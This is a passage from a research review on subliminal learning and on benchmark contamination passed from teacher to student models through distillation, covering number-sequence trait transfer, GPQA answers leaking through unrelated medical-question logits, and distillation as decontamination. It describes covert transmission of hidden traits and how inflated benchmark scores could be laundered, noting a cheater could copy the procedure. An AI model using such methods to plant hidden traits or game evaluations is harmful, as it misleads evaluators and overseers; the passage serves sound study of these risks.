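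The most important gap in practice is the case where teacher and student start from different weights, because a student smaller than its teacher cannot start from the same ones. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this case in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and variants that had different starting weights or were trained on the same text in a different order. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any student trained on an unaltered model's numbers did.

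| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Teacher and student therefore do not need to start from the same weights, but in Pythia a shared start makes transfer through numbers much stronger. The largest gains between different models often came after training so long that it harmed the student's general language ability. The difference was smaller in OLMo, a second model family, where the median gain was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points for models with different starts and training texts.

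In on-policy distillation, where students wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's soft labels, pairs of different models did about as well as copies of the same model, so the advantage of a shared start disappeared. But soft labels can transfer a preference more directly. A teacher that likes bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability even in text that never mentions bears, and the student copies that probability. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M, though some of the preference still passed between copies of the same model.

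These experiments also weaken the suggestion from the random-label work that saving only the top probabilities would block a leak. Tang and colleagues computed the loss on only the teacher's few most likely tokens at each position. The preference transferred best when they used 5 to 30 tokens, and less well when they used all 50,304.

### The dispute over language models

Researchers disagree about how the effect works in language models trained on number sequences. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) traced it to "divergence tokens", the few places where teachers with different preferences would produce different next tokens. For example, a cat-loving teacher might continue a list with 412 where an owl-loving one would continue it with 415. Nief and colleagues report that the effect vanished when training skipped these tokens.

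Tang and colleagues found that much of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same frequencies but did not depend on the prompt or the rest of the list. Pythia students still acquired 40–92% of the original preference, but OLMo students acquired only 5–36%. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so how much of the signal lies in the frequencies seems to depend on the model.

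Divergence tokens show where the signal is but not what the student learns from it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student mostly learns a single steering vector, a fixed set of values added to the model's internal activations. They computed the average change that a "you love cats" prompt makes to those activations. When they added this vector to a model without the prompt, students trained on the numbers it generated still acquired the preference. Removing the vector from a prompted teacher prevented nearly all of the transfer. The student's activations shifted in a similar direction during training. Undoing that shift removed more than half of the new behaviour, but a substantial part remains unexplained.

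Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found a similar shift only when they had used a steering vector to give the teacher its preference. Students of prompted teachers acquired the preference without the shift. Hadley and Gultepe used different models from Blank and colleagues and measured activations across the model's answer, while Blank and colleagues measured them at the marker that opens it. These differences may explain part of the conflict between their results.

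Hadley and Gultepe attribute the effect to accidental connections in the network rather than meaningful ones such as a link between cats and the number nine. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If transfer relied on meaningful connections, the noise should have weakened it, but transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Meta's Llama. This fits the theorem, which requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights but doesn't require the data to be related in meaning to the trait.

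Researchers disagree most sharply about whether the effect depends on a particular training method. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank limits how complex the addition can be. Nief and colleagues found that, with the default system prompt, the wolf preference peaked at rank 32 and fell to 10.3% by rank 512. It disappeared under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, and they concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models.

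That conclusion now looks too strong. In *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank, Given the Right Learning Rate and Enough Data*, Feng (2026) obtained the effect at every LoRA rank and under full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues obtained it in Pythia-160M under full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent, a method with which Blank and colleagues had been unable to produce it even using LoRA. Training all of a student's weights therefore does not reliably prevent the effect.

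The effect also weakened when the researchers used an empty system prompt. The student that had mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers then did so in only 12.9%. If inherited test answers behave similarly, a student's score could depend on whether the benchmark's prompts resemble those used in distillation.

### Ten generations of students

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on number sequences generated by the owl-preferring model. They trained another fresh copy on that student's numbers, and so on for ten generations.

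The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Its students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%, averaged over three chains. The original model did not mention owls in any of 300 answers. The rate fell by nearly half in the first step and more slowly after that. These rates may overstate the effect, because the researchers chose two of the three starting teachers based on how many of their answers passed the numbers-only filter. In a fourth chain, the teacher wrote mostly words, so few of its answers passed and the preference disappeared.

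With an empty system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, but its activations were still shifted towards those of the original teachers. When the researchers added the tenth-generation students' shifts to the original model at the strongest setting, it mentioned owls in 18.9% of its answers under the same empty prompt, averaged over the three chains. A student can evidently carry a trait that an ordinary test does not reveal. But every generation restarted from the same weights, which is the most favourable case for transfer, and repeated distillation of test answers may behave differently.

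### One preference and many answers

Most of these studies test the transfer of one broad preference, whereas a memorised test consists of many separate facts. The theorem applies to both, because L_mem can be the loss on any set of items. But it guarantees only that the total loss falls, so the student may get worse at some items while it improves on others.

A preference for owls is also easier to pass on than the answer to one chemistry question. The preference can affect every list the teacher writes, so thousands of lists can all provide evidence of it, while the answer may hardly affect them. Even so, *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) points out that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. Soft labels need less data. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, a few hundred distinct texts, each used many times, produced about 90% of the transfer that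 20,000 did.

Students often pick up only an approximate version of their teacher's preference. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) compared how much each student's probability rose for its teacher's favourite and for 29 alternatives. In 75.3% of cases, at least one alternative rose more. A teacher that liked emerald, for example, could make its student favour green. The student still acquires a preference this way, but approximate transfer of a memorised answer would not help on a multiple-choice test, which gives no credit for choosing an option similar to the right one.

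Dubiński and colleagues tested whether skills, rather than preferences, could transfer. They taught a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random network, then trained a student on the teacher's word lists and general answers, with digits and task-related words removed. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs and the student's explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. The student needed the teacher's probabilities, because a student trained only on the teacher's text explained none of the variation. Text alone did improve an existing skill, raising letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%.

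Both skills, like recognising digits, apply general rules to new inputs. A memorised answer is more like another tested trait, answering in French whenever the prompt contains a woman's name, because both are responses to a particular trigger. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names from the teacher's training and for none with male names. Like the random-label teachers, a contaminated teacher would have to pass on hundreds of such links between questions and answers, but it would have to do so through clean data.

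## Experiments on classification benchmarks with teachers trained on the test set

The two main experiments on inherited scores in classification, where a model chooses from a fixed set of answers, seem to contradict each other. In *Data Laundering*, a student of a contaminated teacher scored 48 percentage points higher on GPQA than a model with no teacher. Luo, Vázquez and colleagues (*Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, 2026) ran a better-controlled experiment on eight other benchmarks and found much smaller gains, most statistically insignificant. They concluded that distillation mostly removes contamination.

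### Passing GPQA answers through medical questions

For the GPQA experiment, Mansurov and colleagues made the teacher by keeping only two of the 12 layers of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained the teacher on the 198 questions and answers of GPQA Diamond and no other exam questions, and it then got 95.45% of the 198 questions right.

The medical questions were 20,000 items from MedMCQA, a collection from Indian medical entrance exams. The teacher had never trained on medical exams, so its logits for the four options were useless for answering the questions, but they still depended on the weights that training on GPQA had changed. The student, another two-layer BERT, trained for ten passes through the medical questions to match the teacher's logits. In the main runs the weight α was 1, so the student did not train on the correct medical answers.

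The researchers repeated the procedure with other models and a second benchmark, MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU. They also tried replacing the medical questions with RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions from English exams in Chinese schools. Every contaminated teacher scored at least 92% on the test it had memorised. Two-layer BERT and GPT-2 models without a teacher scored between 25% and 27%.

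| Student | Teacher | GPQA via MedMCQA | GPQA via RACE | MMLU-Redux via MedMCQA | MMLU-Redux via RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2 layers | BERT, 2 layers | 73.94% | 69.16% | 62.31% | 47.14% |
| BERT, 2 layers | BERT, 12 layers | 59.39% | 46.44% | 47.00% | 38.49% |
| BERT, 12 layers | BERT, 12 layers | 69.74% | 32.84% | 52.28% | 47.33% |
| GPT-2, 2 layers | GPT-2, 2 layers | 43.01% | 35.35% | 33.17% | 32.49% |
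| GPT-2, 12 layers | GPT-2, 12 layers | 50.34% | 41.07% | 39.06% | 37.38% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.2, 3B | 35.85% | 32.32% | 40.48% | 39.13% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Llama 3.2, 3B | 39.39% | 35.35% | 47.48% | 44.30% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.1, 8B | 31.50% | 30.40% | 36.96% | 37.26% |

The best student, a two-layer BERT, came within four points of OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the researchers' comparison, which scored 77.30% on GPQA. Its teacher was also a two-layer BERT, so the teacher's score shows how much that design gains from training directly on the test set. The student kept about 69% of the direct gain, while the two-layer GPT-2 student kept about 22%.

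The Llama results are harder to interpret because Llama models can answer some of these questions on their own, and the researchers report no scores for the same Llama students without a contaminated teacher. So the 47.48% on MMLU-Redux may include a large gain inherited from the teacher, or none.

Mansurov and colleagues suggest that BERT passes on memorised answers more readily than GPT-2, and that small BERT models do so more readily than large ones. The evidence for both claims is mixed. When students were distilled on RACE and tested on GPQA, the 12-layer GPT-2 student beat the 12-layer BERT student by eight points. The comparison of BERT sizes also involved different learning rates, with the two-layer pair trained at 50 times the rate of the 12-layer pair. With a 12-layer BERT teacher and the same settings, the larger student did better in three of the four result columns.

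### Which results could be chance

A score on 198 questions is imprecise. For a model that guesses among four options, the standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 198) ≈ 0.031

or about 3.1 percentage points, so about 95% of guessing models would score between 19% and 31%. The best student's score is almost 16 standard errors above chance, and luck cannot explain it.

Nearly every score in the table is an average of three training runs. Mansurov and colleagues ran each of their follow-up experiments only once, and some of the effects in those experiments are small enough to be due to chance.

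One follow-up experiment varied α, the weight on the teacher's outputs, for two-layer students trained on the medical questions. The table shows GPQA scores for both versions of the loss.

| α | BERT, squared difference | BERT, Kullback–Leibler | GPT-2, squared difference | GPT-2, Kullback–Leibler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.76% | 25.76% | 26.78% | 27.29% |
| 0.1 | 48.48% | 32.32% | 30.81% | 30.30% |
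| 0.5 | 68.18% | 56.57% | 41.41% | 36.87% |
| 1 | 74.75% | 71.72% | 39.90% | 39.39% |

BERT's score rises steeply as the teacher's weight increases. Because the medical questions are the same in every row, this is good evidence that the improvement comes from the teacher's outputs. True labels do not block the leak, since BERT reached 48.48% with the squared difference even when they made up nine tenths of the loss. Squared differences between raw logits can be much larger than Kullback–Leibler divergences, so α = 0.1 may give the teacher more influence in one column than in the other.

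The researchers conclude that test knowledge leaked at every α above zero. For GPT-2 at α = 0.1, both scores lie within the range expected from guessing, so the claim is weak in that case.

### Repeated distillation and small datasets

Mansurov and colleagues then ran five distillations in a row, using each student as the teacher for the next. With α = 1, BERT's GPQA score was 74.75% after the first distillation and 72.22% after the fifth. With α = 0.6, it fell from 70.71% to 54.04%, as the true medical labels gradually replaced the original teacher's outputs. GPT-2's score fell by three points at α = 1 and five at α = 0.6.

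At α = 1, the first distillation lost about 20 points and the next four lost almost none. The linear theory predicts this pattern if every generation trains on the same questions, because projecting the teacher's weights onto the span of the data a second time changes nothing. Being several distillations away from the contaminated model therefore gives a developer little protection. The preference for owls faded much faster in Vo and colleagues' chain of students, but those students learned from number sequences without the teacher's logits.

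The transfer also needed surprisingly little data.

| Medical questions used | BERT's GPQA score | GPT-2's GPQA score |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 48.99% | 29.80% |
| 1,000 | 52.53% | 31.31% |
| 5,000 | 65.15% | 35.86% |
| 10,000 | 68.69% | 36.87% |
| 20,000 | 74.75% | 39.90% |
| 25,000 | 73.74% | 39.90% |

All of these students trained with α = 1. BERT got 49% of the GPQA questions right after training on the teacher's logits for only 500 medical questions. GPT-2's 29.80% is only 1.6 standard errors above the 25% expected by chance, though Mansurov and colleagues describe it as well above chance.

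Part of the drop at small sizes may come from shorter training. The researchers used ten passes through the data at every size, so the BERT student with 500 questions made about 160 weight updates, while the one with 20,000 made 6,250.

So few questions may suffice partly because there is little to transfer. A list of 198 correct answers, each one of four options, contains at most 396 bits. The teacher's logits for 500 questions are 2,000 numbers, each of which may depend slightly on what the teacher memorised.

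### Nonsense questions

The medical questions share some subject matter with GPQA, so Mansurov and colleagues corrupted them to test whether this overlap affected the results. They trained two-layer BERT students with α = 1 on each version of the questions.

| Training questions | GPQA score |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 74.75% |
| Real questions, each option ten random characters | 56.57% |
| Real questions, every option the same string of a's | 50.00% |
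| Questions and options all random characters | 48.99% |
| Questions and options all strings of a's | 28.65% |

A student trained only on random characters still answered about half of GPQA correctly. Ordinary distillation from a good teacher cannot explain this score, because the training text contained no science and the true labels had no weight in training. The result partly makes up for the lack of a comparison with a teacher that was not trained on the test set.

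Mansurov and colleagues attribute the transfer to the format of the data, a question followed by four options. Their last condition is evidence against this, because it keeps the format but makes every question identical, and the student scores only 1.2 standard errors above chance. Variety in the inputs seems to be essential, as it was in the linear example with two weights. Different strings of random characters produce different logits, which give the student information about many of the teacher's weights, whereas one repeated question produces the same four logits 20,000 times.

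Real content still helped. Replacing the options with random characters lowered the score by 18 points, and medical questions (MedMCQA) worked better than reading comprehension (RACE) for almost every student. To explain the second result, the researchers measured the similarity between questions with Sentence-BERT, a model that represents a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. They found 47 close pairs between MedMCQA and GPQA, and only two between RACE and GPQA. So few pairs seem unlikely to account for the difference, because 20,000 medical questions and 198 GPQA questions make almost four million possible pairs, and average similarity did not clearly separate MedMCQA from RACE.

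### Shared weights and answer order

Two details of the experiment affect how far its results apply elsewhere, and Mansurov and colleagues report neither.

The teacher and student in the two-layer BERT pair probably started from the same weights, at least in part. If the researchers made both models by cutting down the same pretrained BERT, the two shared every starting weight except perhaps those of the classification layer. The theorem on shared starting weights would then apply to a small first training step, and the experiment would unusually favour transfer.

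The cross-size results show that the student and teacher need not match completely. A two-layer student of the 12-layer teacher reached 59.39% on GPQA, although a student cut from the same BERT may still share the teacher's first layers. In their 2026 experiments, Mansurov and colleagues also distilled Qwen3-1.7B into the smaller Qwen3-0.6B by matching logits on general questions. The student scored 29.80% on GPQA with a contaminated teacher and 25.76% with a clean one, but this difference of eight questions could again be due to chance.

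The other missing detail is the order of the answer options. A teacher can memorise the correct letter for each question without learning which answer the letter stands for. If the options are in the same order when the student is tested, the student can benefit from the memorised letters. The 50.00% score with identical options would fit this explanation, because those options gave no information about the answers' content. It would also fit a model that scores each option separately, since the teacher's raw logits for a string of a's still vary with the question.

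The 28.65% score of the student trained on identical questions rules out a cruder shortcut based on answer position. If the correct GPQA answer had always come first, the teacher could have learned to choose the first option for any input, including a string of a's. The student would have copied that habit and scored far higher.

Shuffling the answer options before testing the student would show whether it had inherited the answers themselves or only the letters of the correct options. Either would inflate its score on the original test, but the letters would stop helping once the order changed.

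### A comparison with clean teachers

Luo and colleagues tested whether such large gains are typical. Papernotes' *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?* (2026), a machine-written summary of their paper, describes a design close to the one needed to isolate an inherited gain. For each benchmark, they trained two 12-layer BERT teachers. They trained the clean teacher on the official training set. For the contaminated teacher, they replaced some training items with the whole test set, so both teachers saw the same amount of data.

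The researchers then trained a separate student from each teacher, using the teacher's soft labels for the clean training set. Each student started as a pretrained DistilBERT, a small, general-purpose version of BERT with six layers. The researchers also trained two DistilBERT baselines without a teacher, one on the clean data and one on the contaminated data. They repeated everything with five random seeds.

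The benchmarks are ordinary text-classification tasks. Four involve classifying the sentiment or emotion in tweets and film reviews, and two involve classifying news articles or forum posts by topic. Banking77 involves sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types, and SNLI involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gains in the table are in percentage points and come from Papernotes. The last column is the inherited gain divided by the direct gain.

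| Benchmark | Direct contamination gain | Inherited gain | Share inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet sentiment | 25.66 | 3.25 | 13% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 13.3 | 0.6 | 5% |
| SNLI | 13.1 | 5.8 | 44% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 11.91 | 1.42 | 12% |
| IMDb | 6.9 | 0.7 | 10% |
| AG News | 6.7 | 0.65 | 10% |
| Banking77 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 42% |
| Emotion | 4.89 | 0.7 | 14% |

On six of the eight benchmarks, students inherited between 5% and 14% of the gain that a model of their size got from training on the test set. On GPQA, the two-layer BERT student inherited about 69%.

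It is unclear how many of these gains are statistically significant. In their abstract, Luo and colleagues count only two, whereas Papernotes marks five as significant and lists only Rotten Tomatoes, SNLI and Banking77 as insignificant. The abstract is the more reliable source, but the choice matters less than it may seem, because an insignificant result can mean either that the effect is tiny or that the runs varied too much to measure it. The results on SNLI and Banking77 are poor evidence that the students inherited little, since both gains are larger than most of the others and each is over 40% of the direct gain. Papernotes attributes the SNLI result partly to students that had not fully learned the task.

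Larger teachers gave similar results. With the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 as the teacher for tweet sentiment, contamination raised the teacher's score by 25.8 points and the student's by 1.91, according to Papernotes. But Llama's pretraining data may already have included the benchmark, in which case the "clean" teacher was also contaminated.

### Do the same questions benefit?

If distillation simply weakened contamination, the questions that benefit most from direct training on the test should also benefit most from a contaminated teacher. Luo and colleagues checked this question by question. According to Papernotes, they defined an item's difficulty for a model as

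D = 1 − P(correct label)

where P is the probability the model gives to the correct label. For each test item, they calculated how much a contaminated teacher changed its difficulty for the student, and how much direct training on the test changed its difficulty for the baseline. They then computed the correlation between the two sets of changes.

An invented example with three items shows what this measures.

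| Item | Change from direct training | Change through a teacher, case 1 | Change through a teacher, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| 2 | −0.30 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| 3 | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

The average change through the teacher is the same in both cases. In case 1, every item changes by a tenth as much as it does with direct training, and the correlation is 1. In case 2, different items benefit than with direct training, and the correlation is −0.5.

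In the real data, the correlation was highest on AG News, at 0.32. It was 0.26 to 0.31 on four other benchmarks, 0.13 or less on Banking77 and Rotten Tomatoes, and slightly negative on SNLI. Direct training helped most on the hardest items, but the effect of a contaminated teacher showed no such pattern. Luo and colleagues conclude that inheriting test knowledge is a distinct effect, not just a weaker form of direct contamination.

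Random variation could also explain the low correlation. Most inherited changes are small, and two students can differ on an item because their training runs differed. If only a tenth of the variation in the measured inherited changes were real, and the direct changes contained no noise, even a perfect relationship between the two would produce a correlation of only √0.1, or about 0.32. A low correlation therefore does not by itself show that the mechanisms differ. It does suggest that discounting the items that would be easy for a contaminated model would not correct an inherited score.

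### Widening the gap between training and test data

Luo and colleagues noticed that inherited gains were larger on benchmarks whose training data looked less like the test set. To check whether this difference caused the larger gains, they took two benchmarks with negligible inherited gains and made the training data less like the test set.

Papernotes describes how the researchers split the training data for Emotion and Rotten Tomatoes by similarity to the test set. For each class, such as "joy", they found the average position of the test items in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. They ranked the training items of that class by similarity to this average and divided them into five equal groups. They then combined matching groups across classes to make five training sets with the same mix of classes, ranging from most to least similar to the test set, and trained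 new teachers, students and baselines on each.

As the gap widened, the inherited gains grew, while the gains from direct contamination stayed about the same. On Emotion, the inherited gain rose from 5.9 points with the most similar training set to 8.2 with the least similar.

But even 5.9 points is far more than the 0.7 points on the same benchmark in the main experiment, so something other than the gap must have caused most of the increase. Each new training set had only a fifth of the data, and the researchers added the test items to the contaminated teacher's set instead of replacing training items with them. A test set a tenth the size of the full training set would make up 10% of the contaminated teacher's data if it replaced training items, but a third if it were added to a fifth of the training set. The contaminated teacher also saw more data in total than the clean one. The higher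 proportion of test items, or the shortage of other data, may matter more than the gap.

The GPQA results seem to point the other way. Reading-comprehension questions are less like GPQA than medical questions are, and students trained on them usually inherited less from the teacher. Both findings can hold if the gap between the training data and the test has two effects. A wide gap would make inherited gains larger, because a student whose training data don't cover the test's subject can learn to answer fewer of the questions properly and so has more to gain from leaked answers. But training inputs unlike the test may also reveal less of what the teacher memorised, which would make the gains smaller. In the GPQA experiment, the two-layer students could learn almost nothing useful about the test from either dataset, so only the second effect remained.

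### Why the gains differ so much

According to Papernotes, one criticism of the GPQA experiment is that cutting BERT to two layers left a student that scored so close to chance that its results were hard to distinguish from noise. This objection applies to some of the GPT-2 results, but noise cannot explain a score of 74%. The full 12-layer BERT student reached 69.74% with the medical questions, so a large gain does not require truncation. Truncation does, however, make the two-layer model a poor stand-in for students that developers would release.

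Room for improvement explains part of the difference. A model that already scores 95% without help can gain at most five points, compared with 75 for one that scores 25%. A clean DistilBERT model does well on most of the eight benchmarks, so even training directly on the test set added only 5 to 26 points. The limited room for improvement restricts the size of the inherited gain but does not explain why the share inherited was also so much smaller.

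The loss function explains little, since BERT reached 71.72% on GPQA with the Kullback–Leibler loss, which Luo and colleagues also used.

A more likely cause is what the teachers had learned. The GPQA teachers trained only on the test, so nearly everything they learned from it helped them recall its answers. The teachers in the later study trained on a mixture that came mostly from the ordinary training set, so their soft labels mostly reflected real skill at the task, which a small student might learn first.

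The choice of student data probably matters as well. Luo and colleagues' students learned from questions that were mostly in their teacher's training set. A teacher that has learned those questions well gives soft labels close to the true labels, and in the random-label experiments such labels leaked little. The GPQA teachers had never trained on the medical questions their students learned from. Because these teachers hadn't learned the correct answers, their logits depended more on whatever else their weights contained, including the memorised test.

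Teacher and student were also more alike in the GPQA experiment. But with a 12-layer BERT teacher and identical settings, a 12-layer student did better than a two-layer student in three comparisons and much worse in the fourth, where it scored 32.84% against 46.44%. Similar design may help, but these results do not show that it accounts for most of the difference.

Neither study separated these causes. Researchers could do so directly by training one teacher on GPQA alone and another on GPQA mixed with many medical questions, then distilling each into an identical student on the same data. If the second student's inherited gain were much smaller, the mixture would be the main reason the two studies disagree.

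When developers use a contaminated teacher by accident, it is usually a general model that has seen some test items among a vast amount of other text. In that respect, such teachers resemble Luo and colleagues' more than the GPQA ones, but someone who wanted to cheat could copy the GPQA procedure exactly.

### Distillation as decontamination

Luo and colleagues argue that distillation should work as "an effective decontamination technique". A developer with a contaminated model could distil it on clean data and use the student, whose scores would be more trustworthy than the teacher's. Their results support this for tasks like the ones they tested. On tweet sentiment, the student gained 3.25 points from its teacher's contamination, while a model of the same size gained 25.66 points from training directly on the test set.

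Distillation reduces contamination but doesn't remove it, and three points can still change the order of models with similar scores. The method works only if the student's data are clean, and developers often can't be sure of that. Developers who are sure can avoid inherited answers altogether by training a model on those data without a teacher, but distillation is still worthwhile when the teacher's real skills make up for the risk.

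The claim is also weakest for the benchmarks developers most often use to compare large language models. Tests such as GPQA are hard, and no large official training set matches them closely. If inherited gains grow with the gap between training and test data, as Luo and colleagues found, a contaminated teacher should matter most on such tests. The GPQA experiment is the extreme case, and BERT still scored 72% there after five distillations in a row.

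Luo and colleagues limit their claim to classification tasks in their paper's title, and their evidence covers only those tasks. A classifier's soft label for a tweet's sentiment contains only a few probabilities, far fewer than a language model's. According to Papernotes, even slight contamination of the teacher has improved a student's results in search ranking.

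## Experiments on search ranking and on teacher-generated text

The search-ranking result comes from *Training on the Test Model* (Kalal and colleagues, November 2024), one of the first experiments with deliberately contaminated teachers. A ranking model scores each document in a set against a search query and sorts the documents by score. Test judgements, the human ratings of how well each document answers a query, made up less than 0.1% of the teacher's training examples, but contamination still raised one student's score considerably.

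Developers distil ranking models because the best ones are slow. In *Improving Efficient Neural Ranking Models with Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation*, Hofstätter, Althammer and colleagues (2020) found that a model that reads the query together with each passage took 950 milliseconds to score 1,000 passages. A model that reads them separately, so that passages can be processed in advance, took 23 milliseconds but ranked less well. Distillation narrows that gap in quality.

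### How a ranking is scored

Kalal and colleagues measured nDCG@10, which stands for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results. It rewards a model for placing the most relevant documents near the top. If g_i is the human grade of the document in position i, the discounted cumulative gain is

DCG = Σ g_i / log₂(i + 1)

summed over the first ten positions. Dividing it by the DCG of the best possible order gives nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1. The table shows three ways to order three documents with grades 2 (highly relevant), 1 (somewhat relevant) and 0 (irrelevant).

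| Grades in ranked order | DCG | nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 2.631 | 1.000 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 2.500 | 0.950 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 1.762 | 0.670 |

A mistake at the top of the ranking lowers a query's score much more than one further down. The final score is the average over all test queries.

### What a ranking student copies

Student ranking models commonly learn from one of three losses, which differ in how much of the teacher's output they use. Suppose the teacher gives two documents the scores 9 and 5.

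An order-only loss uses only which of two documents the teacher ranks higher. In a common version, RankNet, the loss for a pair is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the student's score for the document the teacher ranks higher minus its score for the other. If the student's scores are 2 and −1, m is 3 and the loss is about 0.05. If those scores are swapped, m is −3 and the loss is about 3.05.

A margin loss also uses the size of the teacher's gap, which is 4 here. The loss is the squared difference between the student's gap and the teacher's, (3 − 4)² = 1. Hofstätter and colleagues proposed it because models of different designs produce scores in very different ranges, and a student can match its teacher's gaps without matching the teacher's range. The loss does not use the human labels, so they do not correct what a contaminated teacher passes on.

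The third kind is the Kullback–Leibler loss of ordinary logit distillation, applied to the scores of all of a query's documents.

Ten documents can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so one ranking of ten can carry up to 22 bits of information about the teacher. In the linear example with two weights, a teacher's yes-or-no answers to two new inputs, at most two bits, were enough to recover four memorised labels.

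### A large gain on one collection and none on another

With the order-only loss, contaminating the teacher raised the student's nDCG@10 on TREC COVID from 0.604 to 0.718. TREC COVID is a collection of researchers' questions about the pandemic. *Information Retrieval in an Infodemic* describes how the collection grew to 50 topics over five rounds, with domain experts grading the documents.

The rise is large by the standards of the field. Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025), in *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?*, tested released ranking models on the same collection. A tiny BERT model scored 0.615 and ColBERT-v2, a widely used and much stronger model, scored 0.726. Contamination raised the student's score by about as much as the gap between these two models, though the comparison is rough because the models in the two studies may have ranked different candidate documents.

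On Deep Learning 2020, a collection of 54 web-search queries, students of contaminated teachers scored no better in some settings and worse in others. A moderate effect could be missed with so few queries. If the change in nDCG had a standard deviation of 0.25 across queries, the average over 54 queries would have a standard error of 0.034, and a true gain of 0.05 would be hard to tell from zero. Under the same assumption, the rise of 0.114 on TREC COVID would be more than three standard errors.

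The two collections also differ in how closely they resemble the data ranking models usually train on. Most train on MS MARCO, a set of real web searches, and Deep Learning 2020 uses passages from the same source. The medical research questions in the other collection resemble MS MARCO less. Luo and colleagues found larger inherited gains on classification tasks when the training data was less similar to the test data, and the ranking results fit that pattern.

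Kalal and colleagues also found that contaminating the teacher with one collection's judgements could raise a student's score on another. The teacher must have learned something more general from those judgements, because memorised judgements apply only to particular queries and documents and cannot explain the higher score.

The judgements may have been better training data. According to Hofstätter and colleagues, MS MARCO marks fewer than two relevant passages per query and no irrelevant ones, so developers choose passages at random from an older search system's results and treat them as irrelevant, although some are relevant. A test collection contains human grades for many documents per query, including poor documents that look relevant. Training on even a few of these grades could improve a model's ranking in general. Some of the 0.114 may therefore be real improvement, which would also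 appear on queries that nobody had judged when the teacher was trained. Abdallah and colleagues built FutureQueryEval, which could test this for older teachers because its queries were absent from language models' training data until May 2025.

### Inherited answers and inherited skill

A teacher trained on test items can learn their answers or get better at that kind of task, and either can pass to a student. Inherited answers raise the student's score only on that test, while inherited skill also helps with new questions of the same kind. That skill may be as narrow as handling the test's format.

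Practising a task can raise a model's benchmark score considerably. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 language models on two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school maths problems). Models trained after November 2023 beat older models trained with the same amount of computing power by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When the researchers trained every model on the same practice questions for each task, the newer models' advantage disappeared.

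They also showed that much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU came from the format. On ARC-Challenge, newer models were clearly better than older ones at choosing among lettered options, but the two groups did about equally well when the researchers instead compared the probability each model assigned to the wording of each answer.

Spiesberger and colleagues separated the two effects by training Olmo 3 on half of a benchmark and testing it on both halves. Because Olmo 3 does not normally write out its reasoning, they had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, write worked solutions for it to learn from.

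| Benchmark | Before training | Half it trained on | Other half | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning over stories) | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 0.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 5.0 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 14.2 |

On MuSR, the model improved just as much on questions it had not trained on, so nearly all of the gain came from skill. That skill was narrow, since the model did no better on TrueDetective, a benchmark of detective stories, although its score there was close to chance, so a small improvement might not have shown. On MBPP, most of the gain came from having seen the particular problems. The ZebraLogic result is less clear, because Olmo 3's earlier training data already contained about half of that test.

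### Teachers trained on GPQA and ARC-Challenge

In 2026 experiments, Mansurov and colleagues tested whether either kind of gain can pass through text unrelated to the benchmark. They used two teachers, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B. Each taught a copy of its original version and a smaller model from the same family (Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma-2B, respectively).

One version of each teacher trained on all 448 questions in the main GPQA set. The students' test, GPQA Diamond, is a subset of 198 of those questions, so this version was contaminated. Another version trained on the 1,119 training questions of ARC-Challenge, none of which are in the test set. Both versions learned to answer with only a single letter.

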